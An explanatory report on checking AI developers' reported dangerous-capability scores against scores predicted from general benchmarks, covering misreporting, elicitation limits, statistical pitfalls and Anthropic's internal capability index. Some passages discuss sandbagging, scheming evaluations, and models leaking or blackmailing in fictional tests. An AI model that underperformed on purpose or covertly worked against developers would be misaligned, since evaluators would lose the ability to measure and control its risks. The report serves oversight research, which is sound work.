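# Independent versus developer-reported benchmarks in checks on AI developers' risk scores

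## What does the consistency check compare, and who supplies its inputs?

Companies that build large AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. Each test produces a dangerous-capability score, or risk score for short, which the company usually publishes in the model's system card, its report on testing a new model. Outsiders who doubt a low score can rarely repeat the test, because they may lack the money, the test questions or enough access to the model.

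A consistency check is an easier way for an outsider to examine a developer's reported risk score. The outsider takes the model's results on ordinary tests of mathematics, science and programming, uses earlier models to estimate the risk score that usually goes with such results, and compares that estimate with the reported score. If the reported score is far lower, somebody should find out why. But the developer may also have supplied the ordinary test results, in which case it controls both sides of the comparison.

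### General benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench has real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub. These are general benchmarks. A high score on one is no cause for alarm, and developers advertise high scores.

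Dangerous-capability tests cover a narrower set of skills. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists the usual subjects as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and autonomous AI research. Testers may have novices work through a simulated attack with and without a model's help, and measure how much the help improves their success. Other tests look just like a general benchmark. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon reported that its model correctly answered 84% of the questions on WMDP-BIO, a set of 1,273 four-way multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing would give about 25%. That score is developer-reported, meaning the model's own maker measured and published it. An independent score comes from a body that the developer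 does not control.

These results can affect whether a model needs safeguards or further assessment before release. In their published safety frameworks, developers set thresholds in advance by naming the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. A model that reaches a threshold needs those safeguards, or at least a further assessment before release. The developers themselves decide whether a model has reached one, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes for cyber risks.

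### Why one kind of score helps predict the other

Developers already infer how dangerous a model is from its general ability. If a new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks than an older model that its developer judged safe to release, the developer may infer that the new one is safe too. The Frontier Model Forum reports that this comparison can usually settle the question for models behind the frontier. The consistency check applies the same reasoning to the developer's own risk score.

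The inference works to the extent that scores on different tests rise and fall together, and they mostly do. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared 17 benchmarks in pairs by rank correlation, which equals 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Epoch's method note on the same page gives the number of benchmarks as 15 and swaps the two category figures, apparently by mistake.) The 0.68 matters most here, because a cyberattack test shares little subject matter with most of the benchmarks that would be used to predict its score. That figure probably overstates somewhat the agreement the check can rely on. Some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost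 any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. A check on a new model has to distinguish between models of similar age, where the agreement is weaker.

Researchers have been predicting hard-to-measure abilities from easy benchmarks for a few years. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected standard benchmark results for 77 models and applied principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping measurements with a few weighted sums. Three sums accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80%. They then used fits on weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do at agentic tasks, which take many steps and involve using tools.

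In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains only about half the variance in scores across a newer and more varied set of benchmarks. A weaker second component separates Anthropic's Claude models, which do well on agent tasks and less well on vision and advanced mathematics, from the rest. The dominant component may reflect a single underlying ability that drives all the scores, or separate abilities that developers improve together because their customers want all of them. The difference matters a great deal for a consistency check because, under the second explanation, a developer that truly put no effort into cyber skills would have a model that scores well below its expected cyber score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) also raises the possibility that the dominant factor is largely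 a proxy for model size. If so, it could still predict well for typical models but badly for a small model with specialised training.

The clearest warning comes from Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), which found that tests of skills scheming seems to need poorly predicted results on tests of scheming itself. Scheming here means covertly working against the developer or user in pursuit of a goal. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, first built "precursor" tests of skills such as reasoning about oneself and about what other people know. It later built the scheming tests and ran both sets on 22 models, 100 times per test. The easy precursor tests helped somewhat with prediction, but the hard ones were useless or misleading, partly because they required one odd insight that even strong models missed, so many models scored zero.

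General ability correlated strongly with the precursor scores (0.816), but its correlation with the scheming scores was only 0.412 and not statistically significant. Apollo Research points out that its scheming tests mix what a model can do with what it is inclined to do. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. A composite of MMLU and GPQA had a rank correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios. A consistency check therefore suits tests of ability, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, but tests of conduct have no comparable trend line to check against. Apollo's precursors had looked sensible in theory, which is a good reason to establish any such relation on past models before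 relying on it.

### From benchmark results to an expected score

A capability index condenses a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The method resembles item response theory (IRT), a statistical technique from educational testing that places the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, treating each benchmark as if it were a single question. Their work underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which by Epoch AI's count now combines 41 benchmarks. The core of it is a logistic, or S-shaped, curve:

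predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D the benchmark's difficulty, both in index points. The slope α sets how fast the score rises with capability. It is large when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard and small when they range from easy to very hard. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. When C equals D, the power is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the predicted score is 50%. With α at 0.1, the predicted score is 73% for a model 10 points above the difficulty, 88% for one 20 points above, and 95% for one 30 points above, so even a large gain in capability raises a score near 100% only slightly.

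A computer finds the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the observed ones. Only differences between C and D affect the result, so the zero point and units can be chosen freely. Epoch AI chose them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula fits the scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues report that it accounts for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. It is more likely that Anthropic prioritized code than that it hid its models' skill at GeoBench.

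### The residual, with an example

The consistency check takes the index value as its predictor and fits a line through earlier models, the calibration set, for which both the index and the risk score are available. It then uses the residual, the reported risk score minus the expected one:

r = y − (a + bC)

Here y is the score the developer reported, C is the new model's index value, b is how many percentage points the expected score rises per index point, and a is a constant that sets the line's height.

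Suppose earlier models with an index of 160 averaged 60% on a cyber test, and the expected score rises by 2 points for each index point. Then b is 2 and a is 60 − 2 × 160, or −260. A new model has an index of 165, so its expected score is −260 + 330 = 70%. Its developer runs the cyber test properly and reports 66%, so the residual r is −4. If the check flags models when r falls below −10, this model passes. It would have been flagged only if its reported score were under 60%. The straight line is good enough in the middle of the range, but at an index of 185 it would give an expected score of 110%, so the S-shaped curve is better for models far from the middle.

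Someone has to choose the cutoff of −10 percentage points. If honestly reported scores scatter around the line in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points (an invented but plausible figure), about one in twenty will fall below the cutoff. The index value is uncertain too. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1-mini a 90% interval from about 133 to 138, and at 2 percentage points per index point, that uncertainty alone spreads the expected score over 10 points. The rule can also miss shortfalls in ability. Epoch puts the frontier's recent growth at 14 index points a year, so a model could trail its expected cyber ability by 10 percentage points, or 5 index points, which is about four months of progress, and still pass.

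A flag is a reason to ask questions, but it proves nothing by itself. The model may have refused to answer, which counts as failure on many tests. It may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, a process known as elicitation. Or the model may really be weak at that one thing.

### Who supplies the numbers

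The check requires someone to supply the new model's predictors, its risk score, and a calibration set with both kinds of score for every earlier model. The calibration set has to be reasonably large. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests on seven models, but only +0.02 on 18. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so a trend across seven earlier models could easily be due to chance.

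The developer can supply much of the check's input itself. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers' risk reports include general capability scores, and it accepts the ECI, hard public benchmarks, or alternatives that developers run in-house. These options are very different for a consistency check because they differ in provenance, the record of where a score came from. Five questions cover a score's provenance. The examples are from the appendix to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which traces the origin of each cyber score it uses.

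- Who chose the test? OpenAI built its own set of 15 simulated networks for models to attack, and reports how its models do on them. A developer that picks the test can pick one that suits its model.
- Who ran it? CVE-Bench contains 40 web applications with known flaws. OpenAI runs 34 of them, and gives the model neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. The harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and budget around the model, is also up to whoever runs the test.
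- Who graded it? On ExploitGym a model must get hold of a secret string, which a program can verify. An AI judge then decides whether the model used the intended flaw, and that takes judgement.
- Who decided to publish it? The security company XBOW reported results for six models on an internal benchmark, and Epoch could not confirm any further details with it. Someone who can hold back a bad result can make the published ones look better than the whole.
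- Which version of the model was it? Some testers had an early checkpoint (a saved version from partway through development) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and found it close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skills. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April 2026 was much stronger.

The organization that builds a benchmark may not be the one that reports a model's score on it. The security firm Irregular built CyScenarioBench, but the results that Epoch used came from publications by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, each about its own models. Calling such a score "independent" or "developer-reported" without saying in which respect leaves out most of what a checker needs to know.

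### Why a developer might shade the numbers

Developers want their models to look capable to customers and safe to regulators. Epoch AI recounts that when Google released Gemini 3, it published a table of nineteen benchmarks on which the model led the field. Such tables are now common. Epoch AI also acknowledges that companies may have cherry-picked the developer-reported scores in its index to flatter their models. With regulators, developers want to look safe because a model over a danger threshold needs extra safeguards and further assessment, which may delay its release.

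Developers don't always have more reason to understate a risk score than to overstate it. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating how dangerous Mythos Preview was, and frightening cyber skills can be good advertising. But a developer that wants to look both capable and safe has reason to inflate its general scores and understate its risk score. If it did both without considering the check, it would widen the gap that raises a flag. A developer that had the check in mind could understate its general scores too.

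## What goes wrong when the developer reports both sides?

Suppose a model lies exactly on the trend, so that its true risk score is a + bC, where C is its true index value. Its developer reports a risk score that is u percentage points too low and an index value that is off by d points, with a positive d meaning too high. The residual is then

r = (a + bC − u) − (a + b(C + d)) = −u − bd

The model's real ability cancels out of the residual, leaving only the errors in the reported risk score and index. Understating the risk score lowers the residual, and overstating the index lowers it further by raising the expected risk score. Understating the index raises the residual, which can bring a suspiciously low one back above the cutoff.

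### Which misreporting hides a low risk score

The earlier cyber example had a slope of 2 and a cutoff of −10. Suppose a new model in that example has a true index of 160 and would score the expected 60% if its developer tested it properly.

| What the developer does | Reported risk score | Reported index | Expected score | Residual | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports both correctly | 60% | 160 | 60% | 0 | No |
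| Understates the risk score | 45% | 160 | 60% | −15 | Yes |
| Understates both | 45% | 155 | 50% | −5 | No |
| Understates the risk score, inflates the index | 45% | 163 | 66% | −21 | Yes |
| Inflates the index only | 60% | 166 | 72% | −12 | Yes |

A developer that understates both its risk score and the index escapes the flag, and it doesn't need to take a full 5 points off the index. If the risk score is 15 percentage points too low, an index 2.5 points too low raises the residual to −10, which passes. At the frontier's recent pace, 2.5 points is about two months of progress.

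A 5-point difference in the index can correspond to a large or small difference in raw benchmark scores. Suppose a benchmark has a slope α of 0.1. If the model should score 50%, a score of 38% would make it look 5 index points weaker, and customers would probably notice the drop. If the model should score 95%, a score of about 92% would have the same effect on the index. When an index relies on nearly solved benchmarks, small inaccuracies in the reported scores, deliberate or not, can therefore distort it enough to matter.

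Inflated general scores, the usual suspicion with developer-reported benchmarks, make concealment easier to detect. Adding 3 points to the index for marketing turns a residual of −15 into −21. Inflation can also raise a flag over an honest risk score, as in the last row of the table, so anyone following up a flag should check the general scores as well as the risk score. A false alarm at least leads someone to investigate, whereas a predictor that is too low, or that the developer never publishes, defeats the check.

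Leaving results out can move the index as much as changing them. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with an index of 160 on mathematics benchmarks alone but 155 overall. At 2 percentage points per index point, using 160 instead of 155 changes the expected cyber score by 10 percentage points. If the developer withheld the mathematics results, the overall index would fall below 155. Epoch AI gives no general index to a model with results on fewer than four benchmarks, so the checker would have no index from which to predict the cyber score.

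### Weak elicitation can lower both scores

A developer can understate both numbers without meaning to deceive anyone. It only has to test everything with the same inadequate setup.

One common way to economise on testing is to give the model a small budget of tokens, the chunks of text it reads and writes as it works. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this budget at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased scores by 11.9 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points. The gains varied widely between models. On 71 hacking exercises,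 all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a small budget would lower cyber scores too.

Suppose a small budget lowers a model's score by 12 percentage points on a cyber test, and by the same amount on the benchmark used as the predictor, where it should have scored 50%. With α at 0.1, the lower benchmark score makes the model look about 5 index points weaker, which lowers its predicted cyber score by 10 percentage points. The residual is then −12 + 10 = −2, so the check does not detect the shortfall.

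Using HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, as the predictor would have exposed the problem. McFadyen and colleagues gained only 0.3 points on it by raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million, so d would be close to zero and the residual close to −12, enough for a flag. An outsider who suspects small token budgets should therefore prefer predictors that these budgets barely affect. Such predictors don't protect against other limits on testing, such as allowing only one answer. Letting models submit more than one raised HealthBench scores by 14.2 points, and the gains on the other four general benchmarks ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

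The harness also affects scores. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. Starace ran each model with three scaffolds. A scaffold is the part of the harness that organises the model's work into steps. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 14 percentage points between the best and worst scaffold, or by 28 excluding runs affected by a software defect. For GPT-5.5 the difference was 6 points. One scaffold also came with different tools, which may explain part of the gap.

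On the harder tasks, Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most from a better scaffold, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on it. An outsider therefore can't apply a standard correction for a weak scaffold, because the same scaffold may lower one model's score by 5 index points and barely change another's.

### When the earlier risk scores are too low as well

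So far we have assumed that the line through the earlier models' scores is right. But those scores often came from the same developers using the same methods.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the later Sonnet 3.7. Anyone comparing only these two scores would have seen modest progress and nothing odd, but METR, an outside testing group, had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so weak elicitation may not explain the whole difference.

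In the cyber example, suppose the reported risk scores of all the earlier models are 15 percentage points too low. The constant a drops from −260 to −275, and the expected score at an index of 160 is now 45%. If a new model should have scored 60% but its developer reports 45%, its residual is zero. If a developer tests properly and reports 60%, the residual is +15 points, and a rule that looks only for large negative residuals ignores it. Ignoring it would be a mistake, because an unexpectedly high score from a more careful tester may be the only visible sign that the earlier scores are too low.

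More generally, suppose past reports understated risk scores by u₀ and misreported the index by d₀. Then

r = −(u − u₀) − b(d − d₀)

The check measures how far a developer has departed from past reporting, which may itself have been wrong. It therefore misses constant inflation. If every index value, old and new, is 3 points too high, the residual is the same as if they were all correct.

An understated risk score can pass the check even if only some of the earlier scores are understated. Suppose one in three earlier scores is 15 percentage points too low, and the affected models are spread evenly along the index. The line drops by 5 percentage points, so a new risk score that is 15 points too low has a residual of −10, which passes. Many checkers would set the cutoff from the scatter around the line, which makes understated scores even harder to catch, because a mixture of honest and understated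 scores scatters more widely. If honest scores have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and the cutoff is 1.67 standard deviations below the line, the new score passes even when only one in seven earlier scores is understated.

Errors concentrated in the newest models also change the line's slope. Suppose the earlier models' reported average is a correct 40% at an index of 150, but the newer models' reported average at 160 is 45% when it should be 60%. The slope is then 0.5 percentage points per index point instead of 2. At an index of 170, the line gives an expected score of 50% instead of 80%, so a developer could understate its risk score by 30 percentage points and still match the expected score exactly. Such errors could be innocent. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from large token budgets, so testers who keep the same small budget every year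 may understate each generation's scores by more than the last.

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) presents a method for finding suspiciously high benchmark scores, which can occur when the test questions were in a model's training data. The method predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its score on a similar one, using a set of reference models (20 in the paper's experiments). The paper notes that inflated scores among the reference models make the test more conservative, so it flags fewer models. It suggests testing each reference model against the others and removing any that look suspicious. That can catch a single model with inflated scores, but it can't catch an error that all the reference models share, since none of them then stands out.

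### Random error in the predictor flattens the line

Even errors that favour nobody can bias the check. If the index values in the calibration set contain random error, some models sit too far right on the graph and some too far left, and the fitted line comes out flatter than the true one. Epidemiologists know this as regression dilution. Morgan, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Reflection on modern methods*, give the formula, which in the notation used here is

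fitted slope = b × var(C) / (var(C) + var(e))

where var(C) is the variance of the true index values across models and var(e) the variance of the error. If the true values have a standard deviation of 10 and the errors one of 4, the factor is 100/116, or 0.86, and a slope of 2 becomes about 1.72.

The flattened line gives the right expected score for an average model, but its expected scores are too low above the average and too high below it. Suppose the calibration models have an average index of 150 and an average risk score of 40%. At an index of 170, the expected score should be 80%, but the flattened line gives 74.5%. A developer that reports 65% for a model that should score 80% then has a residual of −9.5 and narrowly escapes the flag. With the true line, the residual would have been −15. At an index of 140, the expected score is 22.8% when it should be 20%, so honest developers of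 weak models look slightly suspicious.

A flatter line isn't always a mistake. If the new model's index is as noisy as the old models' were, and the new model resembles those in the calibration set, a high value is partly luck and the flatter line gives the right prediction on average. The line predicts badly when somebody measures the new model more accurately than the old ones, or when the new model is much stronger than any of them.

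How much this matters depends on the index. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.5, which would reduce a slope of 2 only to 1.96. An index based on one or two tests can have a much larger error. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines a model's index to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within 4. The effect is also larger when the models span a narrower range. If a checker uses only recent models and their true index values have a standard deviation of 5, an error of 4 cuts the slope from 2 to 1.22.

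In principle, the error can be corrected by measuring some models twice, estimating the error from the disagreement, and dividing the fitted slope by the resulting factor, which here means multiplying it by 1.16. Morgan and colleagues calculate that estimating a correction of 1.2 to within 10% takes 52 repeat measurements, but Apollo Research's comparison covered only 22 models. The formula is also exact only for a straight line. For logistic regression, *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* describes it as an approximation that holds when the effect or the error is small.

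Another problem is that the usual correction is invalid if the errors in the two scores are related, as Berglund (2012) warns in *Regression dilution bias*. Weak elicitation produces related errors. Suppose it lowers a model's risk score by 2 percentage points for every point it takes off the model's index. Every model then moves along the true line, and the fitted slope stays at 2. A checker who applied the correction would raise the slope to 2.32 and begin to flag strong models whose developers had reported honestly.

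### Is a check on the developer's own data worthless?

One could object that running the check on the developer's own data is pointless, because the developer can defeat it by lowering a second number. Auditing practice gives this objection some support. Auditors also compare a company's figures with an expectation built from other data, and *AS 1105*, a standard from the US audit regulator (the PCAOB), generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.

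Data on financial fraud also support the objection. NC State's *Study IDs Best 'Red Flags' Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* describes research on 429 confirmed frauds at American companies between 1994 and 2014. Auditors' two most common comparisons relied entirely on the company's own financial statements, and neither was a good indicator of fraud. The best indicator compared the company's revenue growth with that of its industry.

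But people who falsify one figure often fail to adjust related ones. Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman (2009), in *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk*, compared companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had charged with misreporting revenue with honest competitors. Revenue growth diverged from growth in public measures of capacity, such as warehouse space or the number of shops, more often at the fraudulent companies. Companies often report these capacity figures themselves, so the fraudulent ones had apparently not adjusted them to match the false revenue. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of ways to detect anomalies in psychology research, similarly notes that people who invent data may overlook the usual correlations between variables or find them hard to imitate.

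AI developers have a commercial reason to keep their general scores high. Suppose a developer understates its risk score by 8 percentage points. That alone gives a residual of −8, which passes the check. If the developer also inflates its index by 3 points in its advertising, the residual becomes −14 and the check flags it. The check can also expose poor coordination inside a company. If one team runs the general benchmarks with a generous token budget and another runs the cyber test with a small one that lowers the score by 12 percentage points, the residual is −12. No one has lied, but the reported cyber score is too low, and outsiders ought to know that.

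If honestly reported scores scatter as before, about 5% of them get flagged. If a developer understates its risk score by 15 percentage points but reports the index correctly, the chance of a flag is about 80%, so a flag is strong evidence that something is wrong. If the index is also 5 points too low, the chance falls to about 20%. A pass is then very weak evidence of honest reporting, because about 80% of understated scores would pass, compared with about 95% of honest ones. A flag raised on the developer's own figures therefore deserves a follow-up, but a pass is reassuring only to someone with good reason to think the general scores aren't too low.

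### Why independent predictors are not enough

If an outside body measures the new model's index, d should be close to zero, and the developer can no longer make a low risk score look normal by also reporting low general scores. But outside measurement of the index doesn't correct u₀, the understatement in the earlier risk scores. If the earlier scores and the new one are all 15 percentage points too low, the residual is still zero, however accurate the index is.

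Replacing only some of the developer-reported index values with independent ones can hide an understated risk score. Suppose the earlier models' developers inflated their index values by 3 points. If a new developer does the same and understates its risk score by 15 percentage points, the residual is −15 and the model is flagged. If the checker then replaces only the new model's index with an accurate independent value, the line still reflects the earlier models' inflated values. The expected score at the new model's true index is therefore 6 percentage points too low, so the residual shrinks to −9 and the model is no longer flagged. To avoid this, the checker has to replace the index values of all the models or none.

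Correcting the line itself requires independent risk scores for the earlier models, though perhaps not very many. Ruan and colleagues, whose method predicts complex abilities from ordinary benchmarks, found that 12 well-chosen models gave about the same overall accuracy as the full set of 47. Those were open models that anyone could download and run. For closed models, an outsider would need the dangerous-capability test and access to the old versions without the filters that now block many of the test's requests.

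## What happens when a developer builds its own capability index?

In the cases covered so far, an outsider combined the developer's benchmark scores into an index. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also calculated its own index, mostly from benchmarks that outsiders can't see. The index first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A day later, the company renamed it the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, to avoid confusion with Epoch AI's public index.

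Anthropic uses the AECI to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI research, not to predict scores on biological or cyber tests, so the index is not itself a consistency check. But it is an obvious choice of predictor for such a check, at least for Claude models.

### How Anthropic calculates the AECI

Anthropic started from Epoch AI's method and added its own data. The first version covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. If a model can run with or without step-by-step reasoning, Anthropic counts the two settings as separate models. The method can estimate a model's capability from whatever benchmark scores are available, with wider error bars when there are few.

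Only a few benchmarks and models link Anthropic's internal scores to the public ones. Without any link, one could add 10 points to every internally tested model and every internal benchmark and the formula would fit just as well, because it depends only on the differences between them. The links prevent this, but an error in them shifts all the internally tested models together. Suppose four benchmarks provide the link, and each alone would misplace the internal models by about 6 points in a random direction. Averaging the four would leave an error of about 3 points. In the earlier cyber example, an error of that size changes a Claude model's expected score by 6 percentage points.

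Anthropic therefore warns readers not to compare AECI values directly with public ECI values. Both scales set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but one shared point doesn't make their units equal. A checker who fits a line to other models' public ECI values can't use a new Claude model's AECI to place it on that line. Mixing AECI values from different system cards is also risky because Anthropic updates the data and refits the whole index for each card, though it reports that the resulting shifts are well within the error bars.

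### The slope-ratio test

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress, for example by doubling its pace. The AECI helps Anthropic look for that acceleration.

Anthropic takes the best-scoring setting of each Claude model, drops any model that did not advance the company's own frontier, and plots the rest against time. It then picks a breakpoint, fits a straight line on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means steady progress, and a ratio of 2 means the index rose twice as fast after the breakpoint.

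For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried breakpoints at each of the three preceding models, and the slope after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

A single jump can produce a range like this. Suppose progress runs at 15 points a year and one model lands 6 points above the trend. The slope measured from a model released six months earlier is 27 points a year, a ratio of 1.8. The slope measured from a model released two months earlier is 51 points a year, a ratio of 3.4. The test can't distinguish a lasting acceleration from one unusually strong model, and Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know whether the new slope would continue. Epoch AI's own test for acceleration leaves less to the analyst's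 choice, because one of its candidate trends uses a statistical criterion to decide whether and where there is a break.

Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio would change much. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. The card contains no figures from either check, and its descriptions of the results are hard to reconcile. Anthropic describes the ratio as relatively stable in the methods section, but acknowledges in the conclusion that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method.

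Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks. A different but equally reasonable set could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Anthropic used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and conceded that this is itself a selection.

The published error bars don't cover that choice, and they are probably too narrow even for the benchmarks Anthropic used. They come from refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would across separately drawn sets. For a simple average, the variance across 80% subsets is a quarter of the usual sampling variance. Unless Anthropic rescales its intervals, they may be about half as wide as they should be.

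Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the bend. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the people behind the advances, who said the AI models of the time had given them little help. Anthropic said this was the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive. Its overall decision that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold rested mainly on the judgement of staff who had used the model in their daily work, which is also hard to check.

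### How the index changed over later releases

Claude Opus 4.7 followed Mythos Preview within days. Anthropic placed it 1.0 points above the trend line through Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the same line. The next three releases for which Anthropic published values were as follows.

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Benchmarks used | Included in the slope-ratio test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
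| Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | Not given | 11 | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 67 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 40 | No |

Anthropic used 11 benchmarks for Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for earlier launches. It recalculated the neighbouring models' scores on the same 11, so the comparison between them is fair, but the result depends on a small selection that outsiders can't inspect.

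Anthropic also changed how it read the index in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June. It plotted the trend from before Mythos Preview and noted that Mythos 5 lay above it by about as much as Mythos Preview had. It took this as a sign of no further acceleration, reasoning that the gap would have widened if AI-driven gains were compounding. The section gave no new slope ratio.

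Two months is a short time for such a test. If the pace had doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, Mythos 5 would have been only about 2.5 points higher over that time than at the old pace, and its interval extends 4 points either way. Errors that affect both models may partly cancel out, but the data still could hardly have ruled out a doubling.

By July, which models counted as the frontier had become a matter of judgement. Opus 5 had the highest AECI Anthropic had measured, 162.1, but Anthropic left it out of the slope calculation, saying it was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5, which scored 161.3. That is reasonable, but the intervals for Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview also overlap, and Anthropic had counted Mythos 5 as an advance. It called the picture for Opus 5 "not conclusive". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reported another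 advance of the frontier in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving.

The most thorough outside analysis of the AECI came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models as well as released ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the result, which was that the AECI rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With the newer models included, a lasting change looked more plausible than a one-off jump. The AECI alone could not show the cause, but METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

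When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) describes the general problem. A rate of progress is meaningful only if each point on the scale represents the same amount of ability, and no capability index guarantees that. Stretching the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster. A consistency check is less affected, because a checker can account for the stretching by fitting a curve instead of a line, provided that the calibration set includes models near the new model's level.

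### What an outsider can reproduce

Anyone can run Epoch AI's method on public scores. Anthropic at first published its AECI values only as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* relies on numbers extracted from it. With those numbers, outsiders can recalculate the slopes and try other breakpoints. But the scores on the internal benchmarks remain private, so outsiders can't drop a suspicious benchmark and refit the index.

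Public data have partly confirmed the result. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on the public ECI, unlike Anthropic's own index. By November, the public index also showed that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled in late 2025, according to the blog post *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The post suggests that the cause may be a transition to reasoning models rather than AI speeding up research. OpenAI's models went through a similar change when the company made that transition in 2024, earlier than Anthropic. Outsiders could therefore find the acceleration without the AECI, but only months later, and they still can't tell which explanation is right.

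METR had examined Anthropic's private evidence on this subject before. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. The report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal research tests, monitoring for acceleration and a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic privately gave METR some of its ECI results and other details. METR found that this material was meaningful evidence of lower risk, but it still needed outside evidence to agree that the risk was very low. That evidence came from its own tests and from months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a risky field of science.

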